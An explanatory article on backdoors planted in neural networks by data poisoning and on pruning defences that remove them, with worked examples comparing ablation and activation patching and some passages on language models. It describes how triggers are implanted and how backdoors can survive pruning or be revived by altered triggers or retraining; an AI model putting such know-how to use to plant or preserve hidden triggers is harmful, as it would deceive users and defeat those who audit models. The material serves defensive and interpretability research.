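# Pruning-based backdoor removal as a test of whether localized neurons are true causes

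## What a backdoor is and why defenders prune neurons

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The term comes from conventional software, where it means malicious code that lets an attacker in, for example with a password the attacker chose (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017).

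Somebody can in principle find and delete the code for a backdoor in ordinary software. A neural network has only weights, often millions of them, which were learned in training rather than written by anyone. Many defences still try something similar by ranking the network's units by how likely each is to carry the backdoor and removing the highest-ranked ones. An experimenter who planted the backdoor and holds the trigger can test whether those units cause the planted behaviour or only accompany it.

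### A face-recognition network with a sunglasses trigger

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) put a backdoor in a network that identifies 1,283 people from photographs of their faces. They had 100 images of each person and used 90% of the images for training. Following an attack by Chen and colleagues, they picked 180 people at random, superimposed the same pair of sunglasses on their faces, and relabelled those pictures as a single target person. They then trained the network as usual. It identified 97.8% of ordinary test images correctly and labelled every test image with the sunglasses as the target.

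Tampering with the training examples in this way is called data poisoning. In the original attack, Chen and colleagues found that 57 doctored pictures alongside roughly 600,000 clean ones were enough for a success rate above 90%. They also measured how often a wrong pattern produced the target's name, which should never happen if the network has learned this pair of glasses rather than glasses in general.

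Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that it classifies correctly, here 97.8%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output, here 100%. In symbols, as Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues give it in their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025):

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target ]

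where x is a test image, T adds the trigger to it, f is the network and y_target is the attacker's label.

Definitions of attack success rate vary. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, count only images that did not already belong to the target class. Including target-class images would make little difference with 1,283 people to recognize, but with ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate network with no backdoor would score 10%.

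Some backdoor attacks aim to cause any error rather than a particular output. For one such attack on a traffic-sign network, Liu and colleagues defined attack success as 1 − A_triggered/A_clean, where the two terms are accuracy with and without the trigger. A network without a backdoor also scores above zero on this measure, because a sticker makes a sign harder to read. In *BadNets*, an early and influential demonstration of backdoors, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested a cleanly trained network on traffic signs with a yellow square added. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, an attack success rate of about 9%. Their backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%.

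### Neurons, channels and pruning

A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron passes a number forward. Layer i computes

a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

Layer i multiplies the outputs a_(i−1) of the layer before by weights w_i, adds biases b_i and applies a fixed function φ to produce its activations. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which returns zero for a negative number and leaves a positive one unchanged. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero, so the same neuron can be active on some pictures and dormant on others.

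Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, which slide small blocks of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter's responses at all positions form one output channel. Since every position in the channel uses the same filter, people who prune these networks treat the whole channel as one neuron.

Pruning means removing a neuron permanently, usually by setting its weights or its output to zero. Long before anyone used pruning against backdoors, engineers used it to reduce computation, and found that they could remove a large share of neurons without losing much accuracy. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further. Defenders usually do this on a small set of clean data and in small steps, so that the weights stay close to their previous values. Fine-tuning takes far less time than training from scratch. Training AlexNet, an image network, can take more than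 six days, but Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it within an hour.

### What the defender knows

In the usual scenario, a user has sent her training task to an outside company or downloaded a finished model, and she does not trust the model she received. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker can add or alter training examples, change the training procedure, or set the weights by hand. But he cannot change the architecture, which the user specified, and he never sees the clean validation data she kept to check the model.

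The defender therefore has the model's weights and a little clean data, but not the trigger or the poisoned examples. Some defenders can only send queries to a model and read its answers, but pruning requires access to the weights. Abbasi and colleagues list limited access to trusted clean data among the practical constraints that shape defences. For language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also assumes that the defender does not know the trigger's form.

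The defender can measure clean accuracy after removing each neuron, but she cannot measure attack success rate without triggered inputs, which she doesn't have. She therefore cannot tell when the backdoor stops working. Liu and colleagues have her prune until clean accuracy falls below a preset limit, in the hope that the backdoor stops working before then.

The researcher who evaluates the defence has the trigger, so she can test whether pruning removed the backdoor. A ranking of neurons computed from clean images alone amounts to a prediction about what will happen on triggered images.

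### Spare capacity

One reason to expect a backdoor to sit in a few removable neurons comes from a thought experiment by Gu and colleagues. The simplest backdoor would be two networks running side by side, one doing the ordinary task and the other detecting the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the ordinary answer when the trigger appears. The attacker cannot change the architecture to add a second network, so Gu and colleagues asked whether poisoned training could make a single network do both jobs.

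It could, and part of the network did resemble a separate detector. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, some filters in the first layer appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in a larger traffic-sign network, but they also measured the difference between its last convolutional layer's average activations on clean images and on triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the remaining neurons. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the sunglasses network and in a speech-recognition network.

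They thought the networks had spare learning capacity and the backdoor used it. Defenders can therefore run the network on clean images, note which neurons stay inactive, and remove those first. This should barely affect ordinary performance. It should also remove the backdoor, and against the early attacks it largely did.

The observation supports the defence less directly than it seems to. It comes from comparing clean and triggered images, but the defender sees only the clean ones. Many neurons that are quiet on clean images are also quiet on triggered images and have nothing to do with the backdoor. Liu and colleagues report that the first neurons pruned are of this kind. A neuron may also respond to the trigger without contributing to the wrong answer.

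Gu and colleagues had some evidence on this last point because they also intervened on the neurons they had found. They kept the convolutional layers of the traffic-sign network, retrained the later layers on Swedish signs, and tested the effect of multiplying the input weights of the three groups of neurons by different factors. Without amplification, the Swedish network classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. Accuracy fell to 45.1% with a factor of 20 and 30.8% with a factor of 100, so these neurons do influence the output. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3% and then 59.4%, which would be odd if clean images never activated these neurons. The separation between neurons used for clean and triggered images was probably less strict than the averaged activations suggested, at least on Swedish signs.

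Not every backdoor uses idle neurons the way those in some early networks did. Liu and colleagues later built one that shares its neurons with the ordinary task, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) cites a study of language models in which triggers that switch the output language reuse components that already handle language.

### Why a planted fault makes a good test

Fault localization is the task of finding the part of a program responsible for an error. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes one common version, in which a tool compares runs that pass a test with runs that fail it, then ranks the program's statements by how suspicious they are. The programmer checks them in that order until she finds the bug. *DeepFault* (2019) applied the method to neural networks, with neurons in place of statements.

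Nobody can find a fault in a neural network the way a programmer finds a bug, by reading the suspicious line, seeing that it is wrong, and tracing which statements depend on it. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which treats backdoor removal as a search for "guilty" neurons, points out that a wrong decision can easily be the joint result of all the neurons in a network, and that holding all of them responsible is no help. A ranking of neurons can then look convincing but rest only on correlation. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) makes this criticism of conventional repair methods in general, including weight pruning.

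The dispute is hard to settle for a natural error because nobody knows for certain what in the input caused it, whereas the experimenter knows what triggers a backdoor. She can add the sunglasses to a photograph and watch the model's answer change while the face stays the same. She can repeat this thousands of times, before and after removing any neuron.

Researchers who study interpretability, the effort to explain what goes on inside networks, have used planted triggers in this way for some time. *What Do You See?* (2020) used triggers as the ground truth for judging methods that explain a classifier's decisions. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used images with visible triggers to test 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger. Without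 a known trigger to check against, many of the highlighted images would presumably have been accepted as explanations.

The experimenter can also train a second network without the poison and run the same procedure on it. *TrojanZoo* (2020), for example, maps which pixels matter for a given class in a backdoored network and a harmless one, with and without the trigger in the image. Adding the trigger changed the target class's map by 8.52% in the backdoored network and by 0.12% in the harmless one. The 0.12% is the trigger's effect on a network that was not trained to respond to it.

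Sun, Chen and colleagues locate suspect neurons by comparing a clean model with a backdoored one. They give both models the same triggered input and pick out the neurons whose contributions to the output differ most. Defenders seldom have a clean version of the model to compare with. The method also assumes that a given neuron does roughly the same job in both models, which is plausible if one model started as a copy of the other but much less so if they were trained separately.

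An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows what it does but not which neurons implement it, because she chose the trigger and the target label, while training set the weights. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) warns that scoring tools against a single correct repair can mark other valid repairs as mistakes. The same problem may arise here, since changing either of two different sets of neurons might disable the same backdoor. The experimenter can still use the known trigger to check any proposed set, by changing those neurons and measuring the attack success rate again.

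Success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, concede that real bugs need not resemble backdoors and call the exercise a basic sanity check. That seems about right, because backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations between one feature and one output, which should make them easier to find than most faults. If a method fails on backdoors, there is little reason to trust it on subtler faults.

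### Where the fault came from and where it sits

The "cause" of a backdoor can mean either what put it into the network or which parts of the trained network now produce the faulty output. In the sunglasses network, the backdoor came from the relabelled pictures of 180 people, which researchers can check by training again without those pictures. To check which parts of the network now produce the target's name when the sunglasses appear, they change the trained network directly.

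Knowing how a backdoor was planted is not enough to determine where in the network it sits. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data in the same way for a digit classifier and a traffic-sign network, but found apparent trigger detectors in the first layer of the digit classifier and only in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network. Locating a backdoor also doesn't reveal how it was planted, because an attacker can edit a finished model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that do this by flipping a single bit in the stored weights. Pruning tests address location by removing neurons from the finished network to find which ones the backdoor needs.

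## What removing a neuron can show about its causal role

A researcher who prunes some neurons and finds that the trigger no longer works will often conclude that those neurons caused the backdoor. That conclusion can mean four different things:

- Necessity: the backdoor stops working without these neurons.
- Sufficiency: activating these neurons produces the attacker's output without the trigger.
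- Specificity: removing these neurons does little other harm, and removing the same number of other neurons does not stop the backdoor.
- Completeness: once these neurons are gone, the network contains nothing that an attacker could reuse to revive the backdoor.

If pruning neurons lowers the attack success rate, that is evidence that they are necessary for the backdoor, at least with the trigger the researcher used. Testing for sufficiency, specificity and completeness requires other experiments, and the same neurons can pass one test and fail another.

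### A network with four suspect neurons

An invented network, small enough to work out by hand, shows how this happens. Let the margin be the target class's score minus the score of its main rival, so that the target class wins whenever the margin is above 0. Four neurons in the last hidden layer, a, b, c and d, respond to the trigger:

margin = −0.5 + 1·a + 1·b + 0·c + 0.2·d

On clean images, all four neurons output zero and the margin is −0.5. The trigger sets them to 1, 1, 5 and 1. The margin becomes −0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.7, so the network outputs the attacker's label.

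| Neuron | Output with trigger | Outgoing weight | Margin on triggered image after removing it | Margin on clean image after copying it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| c | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| d | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

Suppose the researcher ranks the neurons by trigger-activated change, which is how much each neuron's output changes when she adds the trigger. Neuron c ranks first by a wide margin, but removing it changes nothing because its outgoing weight is zero. In the sunglasses network, c might respond to glasses of any kind and have no influence on the choice between these two people. The other three neurons tie for second. If she prunes the top two, she removes c and one of the three tied neurons, and the backdoor survives whichever one she picks.

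Removing neuron a leaves a margin of 0.7, so the network still outputs the target class. But copying its value from a triggered image into a run on a clean image raises the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, and the network then outputs the target class. Neuron a is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the same is true of b. No single removal stops this backdoor, so a researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the four is a cause.

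Removing a and b together lowers the margin to −0.3 and the backdoor stops working, so the pair is necessary. The effect is also specific to this pair. Removing it changes nothing on clean images, where both neurons are inactive, and removing any of the other five possible pairs leaves the backdoor working, with margins between 0.5 and 1.5. The comparison with other pairs matters more in a real network, where removing enough neurons of any kind will eventually break the backdoor along with everything else.

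But the pair is not complete, because an altered trigger that drives d to 3 gives a margin of −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and the target class wins again. A little more training could make the original trigger work again too, by raising either d's outgoing weight from 0.2 to 0.6 or c's from 0 to 0.12. The change to c is smaller because c still outputs 5 whenever the trigger appears. c would therefore be the easiest neuron from which to rebuild the backdoor, although it currently plays no part in it. Researchers have revived real backdoors with both altered triggers and retraining after removal seemed to have worked.

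### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation switches off a component to test whether a behaviour depends on it, and pruning is permanent ablation. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another to test whether this carries the behaviour over. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher chooses two similar inputs on which the model behaves differently and saves the activations from the first. She then runs the model on the second input, replaces one activation with its saved value, and measures how much the output changes. She repeats this for each component of interest.

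A researcher can patch a neuron's activation in either direction. Copying it from the triggered run into the clean run tests sufficiency. Copying it from the clean run into the triggered run tests necessity, much as ablation does, except that the neuron gets its ordinary value instead of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and use logic gates to explain why. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, so copying in either one produces it, but removing only one has no effect because the other remains. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both components, so removing either one stops it, but copying in only one has no effect.

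Neurons a and b form an OR gate only because of the value of the clean margin. If the clean margin were −1.5, the trigger would raise it to 0.7. Removing a would lower it to −0.3, and copying a into the clean run would raise it only to −0.5. Each neuron would then be necessary but not sufficient, with the same weights and activations as before.

Part of the trouble is that attack success rate counts only labels. Removing neuron a doesn't change it, although the margin falls from 1.7 to 0.7. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such all-or-nothing measures when searching for components, because they can make a real contributor look unimportant or give all the credit to whichever component happens to push the output over the threshold. They prefer the logit difference, the gap between the scores of two answers, which is the margin here. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, divides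 the effect of a patch by the full gap between the two runs. By that measure, copying a into the clean run recovers 1.0 of the 2.2 that the trigger adds, or 45%. Copying d recovers 9%, and copying c recovers nothing.

The logit difference can shrink because an intervention has damaged the network generally. Such damage tends to pull all the scores closer together, which reduces the target class's lead on triggered images. To rule this out, the researcher needs to check clean accuracy and compare the result with other removals.

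### A theorem on why the two can disagree

Ablation and patching give neuron a the same size of effect on the margin. Copying its triggered value into the clean run adds 1.0, and removing it from the triggered run subtracts 1.0. The sizes match because the neuron outputs zero on clean images, so switching it off restores its clean value. Many neurons are active on clean images, and for those Khemais proved in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) that the two methods measure different quantities.

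Khemais considers a network whose internal state is a sum:

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σ αᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here F₀ is the part of the computation outside the behaviour under study. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and αᵢ(x) is how strongly input x activates it. Khemais calls the direction and its strength together a carrier. A linear function maps the state to a number s(x), whose sign selects one of two answers. Carrier i contributes βᵢαᵢ(x) to s(x). In the example, s is the margin, βᵢ is a neuron's outgoing weight and αᵢ is its output.

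Now take two inputs that get opposite answers, a donor A and a receiver B:

patching carrier i from A into B changes s(B) by βᵢ[αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)]

ablating carrier i in B changes s(B) by −βᵢαᵢ(B)

The effect of patching depends on the difference between the carrier's levels on the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its level on the receiving input alone, so the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. The proof is a short substitution, so whether the result holds depends mainly on the assumptions.

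To apply this to pruning, the researcher has to use the triggered image as the receiver, since the effect of removal is measured there. Suppose a outputs 2 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones, and the constant in the margin is −2.5 instead of −0.5, so that both margins stay the same. Copying a's clean value into the triggered run lowers the margin by 1.0, to 0.7. Pruning a lowers it by 3.0, to −1.3, and the backdoor stops working. Pruning alone would therefore make a seem central to the backdoor, although the trigger still adds only 1.0 through it. The other 2.0 supports the target class on every image, and without it the network may fail to recognize genuine pictures of the target person.

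How much the choice of method matters depends on which neurons a defence removes. The early defences pruned neurons that were barely active on clean images. Zero is close to the ordinary value for these neurons, so the two methods should roughly agree. The results can differ considerably for neurons that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task.

Khemais also constructed a case in which every carrier is sufficient and none is necessary. It has two or more carriers, each with β = 1, a level of 1 on the donor, and a level of −0.5 on the receiver. On the receiver, s starts at −1. Patching any one carrier adds 1.5, which raises s to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one adds only 0.5, which raises s to −0.5 and does not change the answer. A researcher would therefore judge each carrier decisive from patching alone but dispensable from ablation alone.

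The theorem assumes that the carriers add up, that removing one leaves F₀ and all the others unchanged, and that the readout is linear. The last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier meets these assumptions for the difference between any two classes' scores, because each score is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. An earlier layer generally does not, because removing part of its output changes the later neurons that take it as input. Khemais works out the resulting error for one case in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In this case, an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, feeds into the MLP, a block of neurons in the same layer. Ablating the head usually produces this error, but ablating only the MLP does not.

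### Tests of the theorem

The main tests used small transformers that Khemais trained on an artificial memory task. Each input listed three key-value pairs of symbols, followed by a marker and one more symbol. With one marker, the last symbol was a key, and the network had to give its value. With the other, the key was written in a fixed code, and the network had to decode it before giving the value.

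In one of these networks, the output of the first-layer MLP carried the difference between the two formats. Copying it from one format into the other flipped the answer 85% of the time, and the median patch moved the scores by 104% of the gap between the runs. But after ablation removed the corresponding signal from the weights, the network still answered 57% of inputs correctly in the receiving format, so the component was often unnecessary even though it was usually sufficient to flip the answer.

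This result comes from one component of one network, and Khemais did not repeat the comparison on the second task used to check other parts of the theory. The ablation also removed less than pruning would, because it took out only the main directions in which the activations differed between the two formats and left the rest of the MLP in place.

Other results from the same networks show what happens when the assumptions fail. In one network, ablating a single attention head made it misread the first format 93% of the time but barely affected how it read the second. When the MLP in the same layer was ablated as well, the network read the first format correctly again but misread the second 98% of the time. This could not happen if both removals met the theory's conditions for a clean collapse. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the idealized model's predictions of the edited network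 got worse as the interaction between components grew (a rank correlation of −0.83). Khemais first saw what looked like a sharp cutoff in 14 of these combinations, but it disappeared when the other 25 were added.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, also tested a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on five pairs of sentences in which two people swap roles as giver and receiver. Patching identified six components for each pair. For one pair, copying all six recovered the whole difference between the sentences, but setting the same six to zero left 76% of that difference in place. The effects of patching and ablation differed for every pair, by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Khemais concedes that the theorem doesn't predict the size of the gap here, so these figures show only that a gap exists. None of these experiments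 involved a backdoor, but the algebra should still apply to one wherever the assumptions hold.

Khemais proves that, for a single component on a single input, editing the component's weights gives the same result as replacing its output during a run and recomputing everything after it. In the small networks, the two results differed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error. At least in this case, a researcher can therefore preview the effect of pruning a neuron without changing the model.

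### Redundancy

Neurons a and b are each enough on their own to make the backdoor work, which philosophers call overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the word standardly refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. The obvious test of a cause is to ask whether the effect would still have happened without it. The backdoor would still have worked if only one of the neurons, a or b, had been removed, so this test finds no cause for it.

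*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests of this kind systematically miss redundant causes, and that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Part of its evidence is that pruning for efficiency reduces accuracy very little, which suggests that many parts of a network do similar work.

The researcher can get around this by removing b before testing a. Removing a then lowers the margin from 0.7 to −0.3, which reveals its role. But she has to know which neuron to remove first. A layer with 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the groups get larger.

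Some redundant components are even harder to find because they do little until another one fails. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* classes these cases as preemption. The best-known examples are backup heads in language models, which take over when a researcher ablates the heads that normally do the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablating the original component still had a visible effect, but one much smaller than its normal contribution.

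*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a component's rank can depend on the intervention used to measure its effect. The study used GPT-2 small, an older language model with 144 attention heads, and had it complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". One head helps copy the right name to the output. Copying its activation into a run on a prompt with different names added 2.58 to the logit difference, the largest effect of any head. Replacing its activation in the normal run reduced the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth.

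They call the discrepancy an interaction, and compute it from four runs. In the terms of the worked example:

interaction = (margin with trigger) − (clean margin with a copied in) − (triggered margin with a's clean value) + (clean margin)

For neuron a this is 1.7 − 0.5 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0, as it must be when contributions add up. For the GPT-2 head it was −2.28. So a and the head are both sufficient but seem dispensable for different reasons. Neuron a looks dispensable because b keeps the margin above the threshold, whereas the head looks dispensable because its own effect shrinks when the rest of the network is in its normal state.

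Scores for single components may also fail to predict the effect of removing many at once. Earlier work had identified 26 of the 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Replacing the activations of those 26 lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but replacing those of all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped while the circuit was intact but pushed the output towards the wrong name once the circuit's activations were replaced. A defender who scores neurons one by one and prunes those with the highest scores assumes that their effects roughly add up, which was not true of the heads in this model.

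### The choice of inputs and the size of the set

A patching experiment can only find components that deal with the difference between its two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt locates those that handle the language.

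The same photograph with and without the sunglasses makes an unusually good comparison, but a neuron that responds to glasses in general will change between the two versions just as c does. Comparing the attacker's sunglasses with a different pair, similar to Chen and colleagues' use of wrong patterns, would help distinguish such a neuron from one that responds to the trigger itself.

The choice of inputs also affects the rankings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of copying them in and of knocking them out. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names, but at 0.51 when it used three different names and so had no repeated name to detect. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names fell to 0.15. They prove that the interaction is limited by how far the activations move between the two inputs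 and by how sharply the later computation curves. A small sticker changes few pixels but may still move the activations a long way, so the rankings may disagree even when the two images look nearly identical.

Both methods can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and a value copied from one run may not fit the context of another. Zhao therefore warns that a successful patch does not prove that a component is the only cause, nor does a failed patch prove that it is irrelevant. He recommends patching unrelated components as a control and repeating the test on inputs not used in the search. For a backdoor, this means using new images and preferably varying the trigger.

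Neither method guarantees a minimal set. Researchers usually check that the components they found are enough to account for a behaviour, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest such set. Removing all four neurons in the example brings the margin to −0.5 and stops the backdoor, although c contributed nothing. The researcher can find which neurons matter by restoring them one at a time. Restoring either a or b raises the margin to 0.5 and revives the backdoor, restoring d raises it only to −0.3, and restoring c does nothing. The smallest set that stops the known trigger is therefore a and b. That set is enough for a researcher who wants to explain the observed attack, but a defender who prunes only a and b leaves d in place for the altered trigger.

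## How defences choose which neurons to prune

Every test in the four-neuron example needs an image with the trigger in it, and the defender has none. Instead, she gives each neuron a localization score, which measures some property that she hopes will distinguish the neurons behind the backdoor. She also needs a cut-off to decide how many neurons to remove, because the scores only rank them.

Each score is based on a guess about how backdoor neurons differ from the rest. Researchers have guessed that these neurons are idle on clean images, that small disturbances set them off, that their weights are unusually large, or that they keep working after the network unlearns its ordinary task. Even a guess that is right about most backdoors can lead a defence to choose neurons like c, which responds to the trigger but has no effect on the answer.

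### Inactivity on clean images

Liu and colleagues score each neuron by its mean activation on clean images:

s_k = (1/N) Σ a_k(x_i)

Here a_k(x_i) is the output of neuron k on image i, and N is the number of images. The defence prunes the neurons with the lowest scores first, and only in the last convolutional layer. Later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a neuron there changes the network's behaviour more. The defence measures clean accuracy after each removal and stops once accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

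The cut-off works if pruning first removes neurons that are idle on every image, then neurons that activate only on images containing the trigger, and finally neurons that the ordinary task needs.

The four neurons in the example all tie for the lowest score, so the defender would prune them together. But in a real network they would tie with many unrelated neurons. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor stopped working only after they had pruned 68% to 82% of the layer. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level, but a set that large hardly localizes the backdoor. Pruning the same number of neurons at random would at least show whether the ranking mattered.

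### Response to the trigger

A defender who had the trigger could look for neurons that respond to it. Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to Wu and Wang (2021) in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, the defender first searches for a change to the input that approximates the trigger, then prunes the neurons that this change activates. They point out that reconstruction gets harder when the trigger varies from image to image or imitates a natural phenomenon.

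A reconstructed pattern may produce the target class through different neurons from those the attacker's trigger uses. In the example, the defender might reconstruct a pattern that works through d alone. She would then prune d, and the attacker's trigger would still work.

Researchers who planted the backdoor can use the real trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined trigger-activated change for this purpose:

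TAC_k = (1/N) Σ ‖F_k(x_i) − F_k(T(x_i))‖₂

F_k(x_i) is the response of channel k at every position in image i, and T adds the trigger. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all positions. Zheng and colleagues note that a defender cannot compute this quantity, and they use it only to study how backdoors behave. They define F_k as the response before the ReLU, so a change from −5 to −1 at one position counts as a difference of 4, although the next layer receives zero both times.

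*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition, which keeps the sign of the change and averages F_k(T(x)) − F_k(x). If the trigger raises a neuron's output by 1 on half the images and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the neuron scores 1 under the older definition and 0 under the newer one.

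Iwahana and colleagues call trigger-activated change an oracle metric for each neuron's contribution to the attack. That description is too strong, because the score doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the model's answer. A defence that ranked neurons exactly by this score would prune neuron c first.

An evaluator with the trigger can do better by removing each neuron and watching the result. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, do this with the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For each neuron k they compute two numbers:

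backdoor loss change = L(triggered images, attacker's labels, k removed) − L(triggered images, attacker's labels)

clean loss change = L(clean images, true labels, k removed) − L(clean images, true labels)

With only two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, a margin of m gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)) on triggered images. In the example, removing either a or b raises the backdoor loss by 0.24, removing d raises it by 0.03, and removing c leaves it unchanged. This ranks the neurons correctly. Both a and b get credit because the loss varies continuously with the margin. Removing neurons one at a time could still miss a backup neuron, however.

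Li and colleagues plotted both numbers for networks with six kinds of backdoor. Some neurons had positive values on both, so the backdoor and the ordinary task both relied on them. The researchers therefore sort neurons into four types: backdoor, clean, hybrid and redundant. They also assume that each weight inside a hybrid neuron serves one task or the other, but their plots cannot confirm this because they show only whole neurons.

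### Sensitivity to small changes

Wu and Wang took a different approach, looking for neurons that can set off the backdoor when no trigger is present. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights and bias by factors close to 1:

h_k = φ((1 + δ_k) w_k·h + (1 + ξ_k) b_k), with δ_k and ξ_k between −ε and ε

In this formula, h is the output of the previous layer, w_k and b_k are the neuron's weights and bias, and ε limits the size of the change. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales a neuron's response to a standard mean and spread, and so can cancel this change. For those networks, Wu and Wang instead alter the scale and shift that follow the normalization.

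They then search for the set of changes that most increases the loss on clean images:

max over δ, ξ of L(clean images; altered network)

They ran this search on three copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One had no backdoor, another had a BadNets backdoor triggered by a small checkerboard in the corner, and the third had a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. The search took 300 steps for each network.

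For the same ε, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. In most of these errors, they assigned the image to the attacker's target class, even though the images contained no trigger and the search rewarded any error. The clean network tended to misclassify images as a different class.

Unequal class sizes are very unlikely to explain this. The BadNets attack moves 5% of the other classes' images into the target class, which then has 7,250 training images, while each other class has 4,750. Wu and Wang trained an unpoisoned control network with the same imbalance, using genuine extra images of the target class, and its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network. They also tested a backdoor that leaves the class sizes equal, because the attacker adds the trigger only to images already in the target class. Most of that network's errors were also images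 misclassified as the target class.

Their explanation is that the changes activate neurons that are normally dormant on clean images. Suppose a neuron's weighted input is 0.5 and its bias is −1, so the sum is −0.5 and the ReLU returns zero. With ε = 0.4, the search can raise the weighted input to 0.7 and shrink the bias to −0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.1. A neuron whose weighted input and bias are both negative cannot be activated this way, because multiplying by positive factors leaves both negative. Changes in earlier layers would have to alter its input first.

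The experiment is evidence of sufficiency, since an intervention inside the network produced the attacker's output without the trigger. But the intervention changed all 4,810 of ResNet-18's neurons at once, so it shows that some joint change is enough, not that any one neuron is enough or that the neurons that caused the output are the ones the trigger uses. Iwahana and colleagues argue that backdoor training moves the boundary of the target class closer to clean images. If so, many different disturbances might push a clean image across it, including some that don't act through the neurons the trigger uses.

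### From sensitivity to a pruning rule

To choose neurons, Wu and Wang give each one a mask m_k between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1, and training adjusts them to solve

min over m of [ α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ]

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each neuron's weights by that neuron's mask. The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images. The second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance to its neurons within the limit ε. The balance between the two terms is set by α, and Wu and Wang use α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

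In each round, Adversarial Neuron Pruning starts from random disturbances, moves them one step in the direction that increases the loss, and then adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, it sets the weights of every neuron with a mask below 0.2 to zero, keeps the biases, and restores the other neurons to full strength. It can work with 500 clean images partly because it learns 4,810 masks rather than retraining the network's 11 million weights.

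The masks are found in a joint search, where each neuron's mask depends on the others, so a mask doesn't directly measure how far one neuron can set off the backdoor. When Wu and Wang dropped the disturbances and trained the masks on clean accuracy alone, no mask came close to zero. Pruning the 5% or so of neurons with the lowest masks still stopped a BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell sharply when they pruned more. Training on clean images alone had therefore ranked the backdoor neurons near the bottom, and the disturbances mainly helped separate them from neurons the ordinary task needs.

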